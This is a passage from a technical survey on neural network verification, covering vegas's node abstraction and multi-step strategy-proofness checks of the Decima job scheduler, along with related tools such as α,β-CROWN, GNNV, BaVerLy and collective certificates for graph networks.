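If the solver that answers the queries is sound and complete, so is the whole procedure. When the property is false, a group containing a stage that violates φ cannot pass, so the procedure keeps removing stages until it reaches a violating one. When the property is true, the procedure proves at least one more stage in each round, so it finishes after finitely many rounds.

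Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a stage v1 that must outrank three ready stages of another job, v4, v5 and v6. Each embedding is a single number, with e4 in [−2, 2], e5 in [−1, 3] and e6 in [3, 5]. For illustration, we assume that h(e) = 0.5e and that v1's score is p1 = 0.5·e6 + 0.2, though neither formula is from the paper. In a real scheduler, v1's score could depend on e6 through z.

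The joined range is [−2, 5], so p′ can be as high as 2.5, while p1 can be as low as 1.7. The query fails with the solution e6 = 3 and e′ = 5. This counterexample is spurious because none of the three stages has an embedding of 5 when e6 is 3.

Removing v4 would shorten the range from 7 to 6, removing v5 would leave it at 7, and removing v6 would shorten it to 5. Vegas therefore removes v6. The next two queries both succeed:

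| Query | Highest rival score | Smallest lead of v1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4, v5 and v6 together | 2.5 | −0.8 | Fails |
| v6 alone | 0.5·e6 | 0.2 | Proved |
| v4 and v5 together | 1.5 | 0.2 | Proved |

The check of v6 succeeds because it uses the real e6, which also appears in p1, so v1 always leads by exactly 0.2. With a free value in [3, 5] in place of v6, the check would have failed by the same margin as the first query.

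A better invariant would have made the removal unnecessary. Both e4 and e5 are at most 3, and e6 is at least 3, so all three embeddings satisfy e′ ≤ e6. Then p′ is at most 0.5·e6, which is always below p1, so a single query proves the property. The soundness proof still works when the invariant I relates e′ to other values in the network, but fixed intervals can't express such a relation.

Volume is also a crude guide to which stage causes the failure, because it does not depend on h. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and h uses only the first. One stage has the ranges [0, 1] and [0, 9], a second has [0, 3] and [0, 1], and a third has [0, 1] for both. The joined region has an area of 27. Removing the first stage reduces the area to 3, and removing the second reduces it to 9. vegas therefore removes the first stage, although only the second can have a high score.

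### When merging saves queries

Suppose a group has n stages and vegas removes k of them before an abstract query succeeds. It runs k failed abstract queries, k checks of single stages and one successful abstract query, for a total of 2k + 1. Checking each stage separately would take n queries, so merging saves queries only if k is less than (n − 1)/2.

| Stages in the group | Separate queries | No stage removed | One removed | Two removed | Every abstract query fails |
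|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 20 |

With two or three stages, merging saves queries only if the first attempt succeeds. The example with v4, v5 and v6 took three queries, as many as checking each stage separately. A fourth stage with an embedding between −2 and 3 would not have needed another query.

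In the worst case, every abstract query fails and the total is 2n queries. The last abstract query covers a single stage, where a free e′ can only be less precise than the real embedding, so skipping it would reduce the worst case to 2n − 1.

By this count, abstraction never saves queries when the property is false. The violating stage is a solution to every abstract query that covers it, so vegas runs a failed abstract query before each single check and needs twice as many queries as checking the stages separately in the same order. With four stages in random order, one of them violating, vegas needs five queries on average instead of 2.5. The published pseudocode doesn't run the input from a failed abstract query through the real network, which could sometimes reveal a real violation immediately.

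These counts are only a rough guide to running time, because queries can differ greatly in difficulty. A query may fail quickly if the solver soon finds a spurious counterexample. A successful abstract query may take longer than any single check, because the wider range of e′ leaves more activations in h undecided and gives the solver more values to rule out.

### Forward-backward analysis

Vegas first tries to answer each query with a refinement method that Wu and colleagues call *forward-backward analysis*. The forward pass uses DeepPoly to bound every layer, starting from the precondition. The backward pass assumes that the output is unsafe and moves from the last layer to the first. For each neuron, two linear programs find the smallest and largest values from which the later layers might still produce an unsafe output. The next forward pass combines both sets of bounds.

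If the two sets of bounds contradict each other at any layer, the query has no solution. In a small example from the paper, an unsafe output would require one hidden neuron to be at most −1.5, but the forward pass bounds that neuron between −0.1 and 1. The property therefore holds, and the solver doesn't need to split any cases.

The loop resembles DeepSRGR's, but the linear programs in vegas include only the current layer and those after it, which keeps them small near the output of a 140-layer network. The method also handles the skip connections that message passing creates, by processing a layer only after all the later layers that use its values.

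Decima uses the leaky ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. Like the ordinary ReLU, it has two linear cases. Vegas repeats the two passes until a round settles no further activations, usually within six rounds. If the query is still unresolved, Vegas sends the tightened bounds to Gurobi, a commercial solver, for an exact mixed-integer search.

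### Results on Decima

Wu and colleagues tested single-step strategy-proofness on 298 cases, 66 with five jobs and 232 with ten. Jobs averaged about nine stages, and overstatement was limited to a factor of 20. Each case had a time limit of one hour on 32 processor threads.

To get difficult cases, they ran Decima's simulator, picked moments when the two highest-scoring jobs had similar scores, and made the owner of the lower-scoring job the liar. The share of cases with a violation therefore doesn't measure how often lying would benefit a job's owner in an ordinary cluster.

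The table compares three ways to solve the queries, without merging stages. All three fall back on exact search.

| Method before exact search | Solved, five jobs (of 66) | Solved, ten jobs (of 232) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 26 | 207 |
| One round of forward-backward analysis | 46 | 224 |
| Repeated rounds | 49 | 226 |

The five-job cases were harder even though their networks are about half the size, possibly because each job has more influence on the cluster summary when there are fewer jobs. The first backward pass brought most of the improvement. Repeating it solved five more cases but raised the average time for a solved ten-job case from 206 to 324 seconds.

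A separate test switched off exact search and reduced the overstatement limit to a factor of 8. The forward pass alone then proved none of the 298 cases, one round of forward-backward analysis proved 105, and repeated rounds proved 119.

For the main test, the paper reports that 257 properties were true, 20 were false and 28 remained unknown. These add up to 305, seven more than the number of cases, so if the first two counts are right, only 21 cases remained unknown. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion that this copy of Decima is not always strategy-proof, since one real counterexample is enough to show that.

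Wu and colleagues tested node abstraction only on the 92 cases with at least four disjuncts. Both configurations used repeated forward-backward analysis. The times are totals over the solved cases.

| Cases | Solved separately | Total time | Solved with merging | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five jobs (26) | 18 | 20,600 s | 19 | 13,112 s |
| Ten jobs (66) | 66 | 33,061 s | 66 | 16,028 s |

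The ten-job row is the cleaner comparison because both configurations solved every case. Merging cut the average time from about 501 to 243 seconds. In the five-job row, merging solved only one more case, and the two totals may cover different cases.

Most cases ran two to four times faster with merging. If all queries took equally long, a group of four would run four times faster if the first abstract query succeeded, but only 1.3 times faster if one stage had to be removed. The first attempt therefore probably succeeded often. In two cases, merging brought no improvement or made the run slower, because the abstract queries kept failing and vegas had to check most stages separately. Wu and colleagues suggest that a better rule for choosing which stage to remove might help.

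This result is better than ARENA's with merged labels, where larger batches sometimes lost proofs. Unlike ARENA, vegas returns to single stages when a group fails, so merging can slow it down but can't make it lose a proof unless there is a time limit.

### Later verification of Decima and other graph networks

Wu and colleagues didn't compare vegas with off-the-shelf verifiers because they knew of none that could handle Decima's architecture without a lot of extra programming. In 2024, however, Lin, He and colleagues included Decima in *NN4SysBench*, a set of benchmarks drawn from computer systems. They retrained the network and adapted it to the operations that current tools support. They warn that a violation in their version doesn't imply that the original is unsafe.

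The Decima benchmark has two specifications. The first requires that the scheduler never pick a job whose input depends on an unfinished job, and the second is strategy-proofness. NN4SysBench's project page lists results for ten cases of each. α,β-CROWN and Marabou both proved all ten cases of the first specification, in about ten seconds per case. On strategy-proofness, α,β-CROWN proved eight cases, found one violation and timed out once, while Marabou timed out on all ten. The time limit was 180 seconds.

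α,β-CROWN averaged 26.3 seconds on strategy-proofness. Lin and colleagues count a timeout as 180 seconds, so the nine decided cases took only about nine seconds each. That is far less than the 243 seconds vegas averaged on ten-job cases with merging, but the two figures come from different networks and different cases, and α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor. They don't show whether merging stages would still save time with a solver this fast.

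Vegas builds a new unrolled network for each graph, while the main adapted version in NN4SysBench takes the graph as part of its input, in matrices that specify which stages exchange messages. The input therefore has about 4,300 numbers, and the network multiplies the matrices by values computed from other inputs, which Marabou did not support. The version for Marabou stores the matrices in the network instead.

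The 2026 verification competition includes a benchmark derived from NN4SysBench, but it doesn't include Decima. Ladner and colleagues list only the benchmark's networks for database indexes, for estimating the size of query results and for choosing video quality, so the competition results don't show how the newest tools would perform on a learned scheduler.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) continues the work on exact methods. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues move to another application, networks that predict the state of an electricity grid. Each node is a bus, a point where generators, loads and power lines connect, and each edge is a power line. Their tool, GNNV, encloses the possible values in star sets and can vary both node and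 edge features.

One requirement is that the predicted voltage stay within fixed limits at every bus. The voltage at each bus can be too high or too low, so a violation in a grid with 118 buses is a disjunction of 236 cases. GNNV checks each bus on a smaller piece of the graph. In a network with three rounds of message passing, a prediction depends only on nodes up to three steps away, which in this grid is typically 15 to 35 buses. This shortcut wouldn't work for Decima, because the summary z makes every score depend on the whole cluster.

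GNNV verified 76.8% of the outputs on the 118-bus grid when the power entering or leaving the buses could vary by 1%, taking about 17 seconds per test graph. When the properties of the lines could also vary by 1%, it verified 76.6% in about 21 seconds per graph. On a task that predicts whether a failure will spread through a 24-bus grid, GNNV proved robustness for 99 of 100 graphs at the smallest perturbation, compared with 86 for CORA, an earlier tool, but GNNV was about 12 times slower.

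Tumlin and colleagues describe vegas's unrolling approach as limited to job-scheduler graphs. Wu and colleagues expected node abstraction itself to work for other networks that make a prediction for each node, such as recommender systems and malware detectors. The voltage requirement looks like a good candidate because the last part of the network is the same for every bus, and so are the limits. It also compares each voltage with a constant instead of another node's score, so merging buses could not lose a connection like the one between v1 and v6. The joined intervals could still be too wide, especially if the buses operate under very different loads.

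## Sharing work between disjuncts without merging them

ARENA and vegas save time by covering several disjuncts with one region, and both can fail because that region is too large. A verifier can instead keep every disjunct exact and share the computation that the disjuncts have in common.

### One matrix for all the margins

A margin is the lead of one score over another. The three-output property has two, y1 − y2 and y1 − y3, and a verifier can write both as a matrix C multiplied by the list of scores:

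```
C = | 1  -1   0 |
    | 1   0  -1 |
```

Each row belongs to one disjunct, and a positive lower bound on the row refutes that disjunct. A disjunct with several inequalities needs several rows, but a positive lower bound on any one of them, or on a weighted sum of them, is enough to refute it.

Back-substitution can carry the whole matrix through the network, with one matrix multiplication per layer. Each row still chooses its own relaxation, using a ReLU's upper line where its coefficient is negative and the lower line where it is positive. In the example, both rows use upper lines:

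y1 − y2 ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 1.8
y1 − y3 ≥ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1.8

Both bounds have a minimum of −0.2, the same as in two separate runs. Sharing loses no precision here because the rows never mix.

Most of the saving comes from computing the hidden neurons' bounds only once. In a network with five hidden layers of 200 neurons and 100 output classes, the lower and upper bounds for the hidden neurons take 2,000 rows of back-substitution, and the margins take 99. Running all 99 disjuncts from scratch would take 99 × 2,001 = 198,099 rows, while sharing the hidden bounds between them takes 2,099. These counts measure the work only roughly, since rows that start deeper in the network pass through more layers. A graphics processor can also bound many rows in little more time than one, until it runs out of memory or arithmetic units.

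The same few rows can settle properties with millions of disjuncts. If the true label must stay in the top five of 100, the roughly 71.5 million disjuncts each combine five of the same 99 comparisons. If the first pass leaves at most four margins undecided, every disjunct includes at least one comparison that the pass has ruled out, so all the disjuncts are refuted.

For ordinary robustness, the verifier can drop every row with a positive bound and spend the remaining time on the others. It can start with the row that has the lowest bound, as ARENA does, or use a learned order. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports that Wan and colleagues trained a model in 2020 to rank the wrong classes by how likely an adversarial example is to fall into them.

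### One search for several disjuncts

Branch and bound can also share its case splits. In the three-output network, splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 settles both y2 and its mirror image, y3. Two separate searches would each make this split.

Sharing the tree can also increase the work. Suppose two disjuncts each need splits on ten ReLUs. If they need the same ten, a shared tree has 1,024 final branches, half as many as two separate trees. If they need different ones, the search may first split on the ten ReLUs that settle the first disjunct, leaving the second open in all 1,024 branches. Splitting each of these on the other ten ReLUs produces about a million branches, compared with 2,048 for two separate trees. A careful implementation would return to the root for the second disjunct and keep only the bounds.

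Even with separate trees, the branches of all disjuncts can wait in a single queue, and their order matters when a violation exists. Zhang and colleagues' tool, Oliva, orders the branches of a single problem. It ranks each branch by its depth in the tree and how far its bound lies below zero, and first expands the branch that seems most likely to contain a violation. On 690 problems, it was up to 25 times faster than existing tools for handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10, with the largest gains where the property was false. The ranking does not require the branches to come from the same disjunct, though Zhang and colleagues did not test a mixed queue.

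### Which conclusions carry over

The verifier can reuse bounds that don't depend on the disjunct. It can also reuse any slope chosen for a ReLU's lower line, although a slope that works well for one margin may give a poor bound on another. But reusing a conclusion that assumes a particular unsafe output can make the verifier unsound.

The three-output network gives an example of each kind. Let r2 mean that the ReLU of y2 is active, and r3 the same for y3. The inputs of these ReLUs are x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, so they can't both be positive, and the rule "not r2 or not r3" holds for every input. While checking y1 ≤ y2, the verifier can also learn that r2 must hold, because otherwise y2 would be 0, which is less than y1's minimum of 0.8. If it kept this second rule while checking y1 ≤ y3, it would throw away every input with x2 > x1. Those are the only inputs where y3 is positive, so the verifier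 would miss any violation involving y3.

The verifier can keep the second rule safely by storing it with its assumption, as "if y1 ≤ y2, then r2". It can also share cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten a relaxation, across all disjuncts if it derives them from the network alone. If it infers a cut from a branch it has already proved safe, the cut applies only to the disjunct for which it made the proof.

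Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse rules of this form between an abstract network and its refinement. In their example, a small network merges two neurons into one, and the verifier finds no violation while the merged neuron is active. After refinement separates the two neurons, the verifier can skip every case in which both are active. Their condition for soundness is that every violation of the new query satisfies the stored rules. Rule r2 fails this condition when the new query is y1 ≤ y3.

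A verifier can still combine some disjunct-specific results. The linear bound on y1 − y2 refutes the first disjunct except where x1 + 3x2 ≤ −3.6, and the bound on y1 − y3 refutes the second except where 3x1 + x2 ≤ −3.6. Both exceptions lie in the corner where each input is between −1 and −0.6, so the verifier can discard the other 96% of the input square for both disjuncts. In the remaining corner, x1 − x2 stays between −0.4 and 0.4, and a second pass shows that both margins are at least 0.6. This proves the property without a case split or a linear program. Refining the first disjunct alone gave a lower bound of 0.7 on its margin, so sharing the corner loosens that bound by 0.1.

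*Clip and Verify*, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, uses related steps inside branch and bound. It refines the input region and tightens the bounds of hidden layers on a GPU. In Kaulen and colleagues' account of the 2025 competition, the developers report that it more than halved the problem size and running time on networks that certify a controller's stability.

### What current tools do

α,β-CROWN keeps the disjuncts apart. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that the tool considers each conjunct of a property separately, and each of those conjuncts corresponds to one disjunct of the unsafe set.

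Disjuncts can be treated separately and still be processed in parallel. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN bounds thousands of subproblems together as batched matrix multiplications. The tool can do this because it doesn't need to solve a linear program for each branch. If a branch requires z ≥ 0, the tool subtracts β·z, with β ≥ 0, from the quantity to be bounded and improves β by gradient steps, much as INVPROP weights its output constraints. A batch can contain many such problems, each with its own β.

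Other competition tools compute a set that encloses the outputs and then compare it with the unsafe region. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which write every output as a centre plus multiples of shared terms that each range from −1 to 1. For the three-output network, a zonotope could be:

y1 = 2.8 + x1 + x2
y2 = 0.5 + 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.5e2
y3 = 0.5 − 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.5e3

The terms e2 and e3 cover the error from relaxing the two ReLUs. Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2.3 + 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5e2, which is again at least −0.2. Each further disjunct takes one more subtraction, however deep the network is. NNV has the same advantage with star sets, which it computes either approximately or exactly.

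The disjuncts share less work once the first enclosure fails, because CORA then encloses the inputs that might be unsafe, and this step depends on the unsafe set. An exact set from NNV can still be reused for every disjunct, but it may consist of very many pieces.

MIPVerify, an older mixed-integer verifier, checks all wrong labels in one query by comparing the correct label's score with the maximum of the others, so a single search covers all of these labels.

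No published experiment seems to isolate how much time any of these tools saves by sharing work between output disjuncts. The competition's robustness benchmarks include suitable properties, ranging from one disjunct for safeNLP, which sorts sentences into two classes, to 19 for MetaRoom, 99 for CIFAR-100 and 199 for TinyImageNet. But safeNLP's networks have about 4,000 parameters and TinyImageNet's has 3.6 million, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in results comes from the number of disjuncts. The 2025 report doesn't break down scores by number of disjuncts. A fair test would keep the network and images fixed and compare the time taken to check the margins in a batch and one at a time.

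Some sharing seems necessary given the time limits. The CIFAR-100 benchmark allows 100 seconds per image and leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify. A tool that ran a full query for each wrong label in turn would have about one second per label.

### When one perturbation has to attack every output

Separate checks give the right answer to an "or", but whether a network respects a limit on how many predictions may change depends on which ones can change together. If at most two of six may change, each disjunct of the violation has three particular predictions changing on the same input. Proving that each prediction *could* change doesn't show whether three can change together.

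Suppose a graph neural network classifies six nodes that form three separate pairs. Each prediction depends only on the two nodes in its pair, and an attacker may alter the features of one node. Altering either node in a pair can change both of its predictions. Checking each prediction separately therefore finds all six vulnerable. Adding up these worst cases gives six possible changes, so none of the predictions is certified. But a single attack reaches only one pair, so it changes at most two predictions and the other four keep their labels.

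In general, let c_v(δ) be 1 if perturbation δ changes the prediction at node v, and 0 otherwise. Then

max over δ of Σ c_v(δ) ≤ Σ max over δ of c_v(δ)

The right side lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each node. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 6. Any method that checks the margins separately and counts the undecided ones, including the top-five shortcut above, uses the right side.

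Schuchardt and colleagues introduced *collective certificates* for graph neural networks in 2021 to bound the left side. The simplest version starts with a separate certificate for each prediction, which gives the number of altered nodes within reach that the prediction can withstand. A small integer program then distributes the attacker's budget over the graph to exceed as many of these limits as possible. Its maximum is an upper bound on the number of predictions that one attack can change. The program encodes only the budget, the limits and the lists of nodes within reach, not the network's neurons. In the example, it would give 2 for one altered node, 4 for two and 6 for three, where the collective certificate no longer has an advantage.

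The advantage depends on attacks on different predictions having to share a limited perturbation. If the attacker could alter every node slightly, with no overall limit, the attacks on the three pairs would not interfere, so their separate worst cases could all occur together. A summary like Decima's would also weaken the argument for an advantage, because changing one job can affect the scores of all the others. If the requirement is that *no* prediction may change, either both sides of the inequality are zero or neither is, so joint reasoning may save time but cannot change the verdict of an exact check.

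### Grouping inputs instead of outputs

So far the precondition has stayed fixed while the unsafe outputs varied. Researchers who measure a classifier's robustness instead check the same kind of property around hundreds of images, so the allowed inputs form a union of neighbourhoods. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built BaVerLy to verify the neighbourhoods of small groups of images with the same correct label together.

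BaVerLy doesn't merge the images' pixels. Even for handwritten digits, the closest pair of test images differs by 0.33 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than a typical perturbation. Images of the same class tend to become more alike in deeper layers, so BaVerLy joins them at an intermediate layer:

1. Run each image through the network and record which ReLUs are active.
2. Group images whose records differ in the fewest positions.
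3. Bound each neighbourhood separately up to the chosen layer. This gives one box of possible values per image.
4. Add a binary variable for each box and require exactly one of them to be 1, so that the remaining layers receive values from one real box.
5. Search the remaining layers for a wrong label. If there is none, every neighbourhood in the group is robust.
6. Otherwise, the binary variable that equals 1 identifies a suspect image. Check it alone from the first layer, reusing its bounds, then set its variable to 0 and continue with the rest.

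The loop resembles the one in vegas, but BaVerLy keeps the boxes separate and picks the suspect using the counterexample rather than the volume of a joined box. The counterexample may still be spurious, because a box doesn't capture how the neurons in the chosen layer depend on one another. The bounds in later layers are also somewhat less precise, because they have to cover the whole group.

A larger group shares the computation in step 5 among more images but leaves more ReLUs undecided. BaVerLy learns which group size to use while it runs. For each range of sizes, it estimates a distribution over the number of neighbourhoods proved in the group per unit of time. It draws a sample from each distribution and uses the samples to choose the next size, so it still occasionally tries ranges whose performance is uncertain. The main tests capped the size at four for the bigger convolutional networks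 and eight for the others.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared BaVerLy with MIPVerify, which checks one neighbourhood at a time, on sets of up to 100 images from one class. Both tools are complete, so they give the same answers. Over 20 combinations of network and class, BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average (range 1.4 to 4.1). In the best case, the time fell from 23.6 to 5.8 hours. On mixed sets of 100 images, which had only a few images per class to group, BaVerLy was between 1.4 and 2.6 times faster.

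Choosing group sizes at random made BaVerLy between 1.5 and 4.5 times slower on 980 images of the digit zero. A cruder variant enclosed whole groups in one box at the input layer. In ten hours it proved at most two neighbourhoods robust, while the full method settled all 98 in 1.4 hours. That variant also lacked the refinement step, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate boxes contribute on their own.

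These speed-ups apply to a mixed-integer solver on ordinary processors and to networks with 500 to 7,144 ReLUs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen did not test BaVerLy against α,β-CROWN, which can already bound many problems in parallel.

In 2022, Fischer and colleagues shared work between inputs in another way. Their method analyses thousands of training images in advance and stores regions of hidden values that lead only to the correct label. The analysis of a new image can stop once its hidden values fall inside a stored region. Preparing the regions takes hours, and the largest speed-up that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen cite is 1.21. The method builds on an incomplete verifier. On one network, that verifier proved 56 of 88 neighbourhoods, while BaVerLy proved 69.

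### When merging is worth trying

A rough cost model helps to choose between merging and exact checks. Let T be the time to check all disjuncts exactly, with whatever sharing and parallel hardware is available. Let c be the time for one merged query, and q the chance that it succeeds. If the verifier returns to the exact checks after a failure, merging takes c + (1 − q)·T on average. This is less than T only if

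c < q·T

Suppose that nine disjuncts take one minute each on a CPU, and that a merged query takes two minutes and succeeds 80% of the time. If the disjuncts are checked separately only when the merged query fails, merging averages 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.8 minutes instead of nine. But if a GPU can check all nine together in 1.5 minutes, merging averages 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.3 minutes and is slower. When the property is false, the merged query's chance of success is zero.

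The published results fit this model. Merging saved time for vegas and ARENA, whose separate queries were slow. α,β-CROWN did not merge labels and still outperformed ARENA, although its better search and hardware also account for much of that lead.

Adding disjuncts increases T if the verifier has to check them one at a time, but hardly changes it while they fit into one batch. Very large networks can fill a graphics processor's memory with only a few subproblems, which makes merging attractive again. Similar disjuncts raise q, but they also make a shared search tree more effective, so similarity alone doesn't favour merging. The best candidates for merging are groups of similar disjuncts whose exact queries are slow and can't run in parallel. For graph networks that score every node with the same small network, a verifier could combine the two approaches by merging the most similar nodes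 and sending the resulting queries to the processor as one batch.

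## Properties over sequences of decisions

The properties so far concern a single decision. A scheduler like Decima decides again each time processors become free, and every choice affects which stages it can pick next. Overstating a job's work may therefore not help its owner at first, but may move the job forward two or three decisions later.

### Why separate single-step proofs are not enough

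Suppose the owner of job A can report any amount of work r between 1 and 10, and the true amount is 1. The scheduler first picks a stage from another job, b1 if r is below 5 and b2 otherwise. After b1, it next picks A's stage a1 if r is above 7. After b2, it never picks a1 next.

Single-step strategy-proofness holds at the start, because the first choice never comes from A. The honest report then leads to the state after b1, where a second single-step check finds a violation at r = 8. This is a false alarm, since a report of 8 would have led to b2. The check also doesn't cover the state after b2, which only a lie can reach, so checking every state of the honest run would miss any win for a1 there.

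In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) similarly point out that a learned controller can be robust at every step and still become unsafe, because its errors add up over a long run.

### Strategy-proofness over T steps

Wu and colleagues call a sequence of scheduling decisions a *trace*. Their definition of T-step strategy-proofness starts from a concrete set of jobs for which the scheduler, given honest reports, picks nothing from job A in the next T decisions. The precondition φ_in allows the same overstatements as in the single-step property. The postcondition is that no such lie gets A picked within those T decisions:

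φ_in → unreach({t : |t| ≤ T and t contains a ready stage of A})

Here |t| is the number of decisions in trace t, and "unreach" means that none of the traces in the set can occur. The definition needs to mention only the stages of A that are ready at the start, because A's later stages have to wait for them. For T = 1, the definition reduces to the single-step property.

One feasible bad trace is enough to violate the property, so the unsafe set is a disjunction over traces:

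⋁_{bad t} ⋀_{s ≤ |t|} (the s-th stage of t has the highest score at step s)

With K possible choices at each of R steps, there are up to K^R traces. If ten stages are ready at every step and four of them belong to A, five steps allow 100,000 traces, of which 92,224 contain a stage from A. A verifier can stop each trace at its first stage from A, which leaves 6,220 distinct bad beginnings. These are still too many to check one by one when a single query can take minutes.

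### Enumerating the traces that can occur

Instead of listing the bad traces, vegas builds up the traces that the scheduler can really produce. It keeps a stack of partial traces, which at first contains only the empty trace, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a partial trace from the stack and compare it with the bad traces.
2. If it matches one, stop. The property is false if the encoding of the earlier steps is exact, and undecided otherwise.
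3. If no bad trace begins this way, discard it.
4. Otherwise, find every stage that the scheduler could pick next for some allowed input, and put each extended trace on the stack.

If the stack runs empty, the property holds. The user only needs to write a short program that recognises the bad traces, instead of listing them. For strategy-proofness, this program reports a match as soon as a stage of A appears and discards any trace that reaches T decisions without one.

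Wu and colleagues illustrate the search with two jobs, one with stages v1, v2 and v3 and the other with stages v4 and v5. The requirement is that v5 not run before v3. At the start, v1 and v4 are ready, and the verifier finds that either could run first. It can discard the trace v1, v4, v3 because v3 has already run, so no continuation can violate the requirement. The trace v4, v1, v2, v5 would violate it, because v5 runs before v3.

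Step 4 uses node abstraction. For each job, vegas represents all ready stages by one abstract node and tries to verify that none of them can have the highest score. If it succeeds, it rules out the whole job as the next choice. Otherwise, it shrinks the group as in the single-step procedure, but continues after finding one possible choice because it needs to find every possible choice.

At least one stage must be possible at every step, so the first merged query must fail for at least one job. Merging therefore saves work mainly on the jobs that cannot come next. If five jobs have four ready stages each and only one job can come next, four merged queries may rule out 16 stages. The remaining job takes at most eight queries, so the total is at most 12, compared with 20 when each stage is checked separately.

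### Three encodings of the earlier steps

To find the possible third choices, the verifier has to decide how much of the first two steps to include in its query.

The encoding that needs the least computation includes only the current step. It updates the graph and the stage features to reflect the earlier choices, but drops the constraint that the same input must have produced those choices. This is sound because dropping constraints can only add traces. In the example with b1 and b2, however, the verifier would again accept r = 8 after b1 and report the trace b1, a1, which cannot occur, so this encoding can't prove the property even though it is true.

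An exact encoding includes a copy of the network for every step and the choice made there. All the copies depend on the same initial report, so any solution gives a single false report that produces the whole trace. In the example, the first step requires r < 5 and the second requires r > 7, so the verifier rules out b1, a1. But each step adds another copy of the network to the encoding, and Decima's unrolled network already has thousands of activations.

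Wu and colleagues' *proof-transfer encoding* is also exact, but it avoids most of the copying. Message passing stays within a job, so a decision that changes one job does not change the embeddings in the others. For example, after v4 runs, the verifier needs a new embedding for v5 but can reuse those of v1, v2 and v3. With five jobs and five steps, full re-encoding contains 25 job graphs. If each decision changes only one job, proof transfer contains nine, with five for the first step and one for each of the four later steps. The cluster summary and the scores still need new copies at each step because they depend on every job.

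### Results over five decisions

Wu and colleagues tested the three encodings on 55 starting states with five jobs each. They again looked for moments when the two leading jobs had similar scores, and kept those where an overstatement could lead to more than one next choice. The starting states were taken from these moments and from two and four decisions earlier. Reported values could be up to ten times the true ones, and each run had a two-hour limit.

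The first test was to enumerate all possible traces of five decisions.

| Encoding | Average time | Timeouts (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 350 s | 0 |
| Full re-encoding at each step | 3,582 s | 15 |
| Proof transfer | 1,129 s | 0 |

The average for full re-encoding counts each timeout as 7,200 seconds, so the true average is higher. Proof transfer was therefore more than three times faster without losing precision.

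The current-step encoding was even faster, but it produced impossible traces for 30 of the 55 starting states. In one case it visited 203 traces when only two were possible, whereas an exact search would have had to extend at most nine partial traces. The current-step encoding was faster on average only because its queries are much smaller.

Wu and colleagues checked five-step strategy-proofness on those 30 states. With proof transfer, vegas proved the property for 22 states and found a real violation for the other eight. The current-step encoding proved it for 19 and left 11 undecided, including all eight with violations, since it can't confirm that a bad trace is real. Its 19 proofs took about 770 seconds each, while proof transfer averaged about 1,540 seconds over all 30 states. A verifier could try the faster encoding first and use proof transfer only when that fails, though Wu and colleagues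 don't report trying this.

The eight violations confirm that lying can benefit the liar within five decisions, even with half the overstatement allowed in the main single-step tests. Wu and colleagues don't report at which decision the liar's job first appeared, so a single-step check might have found some of these violations too, and it is unclear how often the gain comes only after the first decision. As with the single-step cases, eight in 30 is not an estimate of how often lying works in practice.

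### Does Decima stay with one job?

The same search can test explanations of a scheduler's behaviour. Schedulers often perform better when they preserve *data locality*, which here means assigning a processor freed by one stage to another stage of the same job. Wu and colleagues asked whether data locality explained Decima's speed.

A scheduler is K-local if, whenever it switches to a job with at least K stages left, it picks at least K stages from that job in a row. A trace violates 2-locality if the scheduler switches to a job with at least two stages left and leaves it after one decision. The check covered five decisions in a single-processor setting, using the same 30 starting states and the same ranges of reported values.

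| Property | Current step only: proved / disproved | Proof transfer: proved / disproved |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step strategy-proofness | 19 / 0 | 22 / 8 |
| 2-locality | 8 / 0 | 13 / 17 |

Decima violated 2-locality in more than half the cases, so always staying with one job can't explain its performance. It could still stay with one job most of the time, because a single allowed input that makes it switch back disproves the property, and that input may be a large overstatement that rarely occurs.

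### What five decisions leave out

Jobs in the single-step tests had about nine stages on average, so five jobs of that size have roughly 46 stages. Five decisions cover only a small part of such a schedule, and the proof does not cover a lie whose benefit comes at the sixth. Each further step lengthens the queries and can multiply the number of traces.

The jobs are also fixed at the start. In a real cluster, new jobs keep arriving, and each arrival changes the cluster summary used to compute every score. An overstatement that gains nothing among the original five jobs might succeed once a sixth arrives. The definition of a trace could include arrivals, but the verifier would then need a separate branch for every job graph that might arrive at each step.

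The precondition covers only lies about the stages of A that are ready at the start. The embeddings of these stages also depend on later stages, so a user might gain by overstating the later work instead.

Unreachability also makes sense only for a scheduler that always picks the highest-scoring option. The original Decima samples its choices randomly, so almost any bad trace could occur. This may matter little in practice, because operators commonly turn off such sampling when they deploy a learned controller, as Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*.

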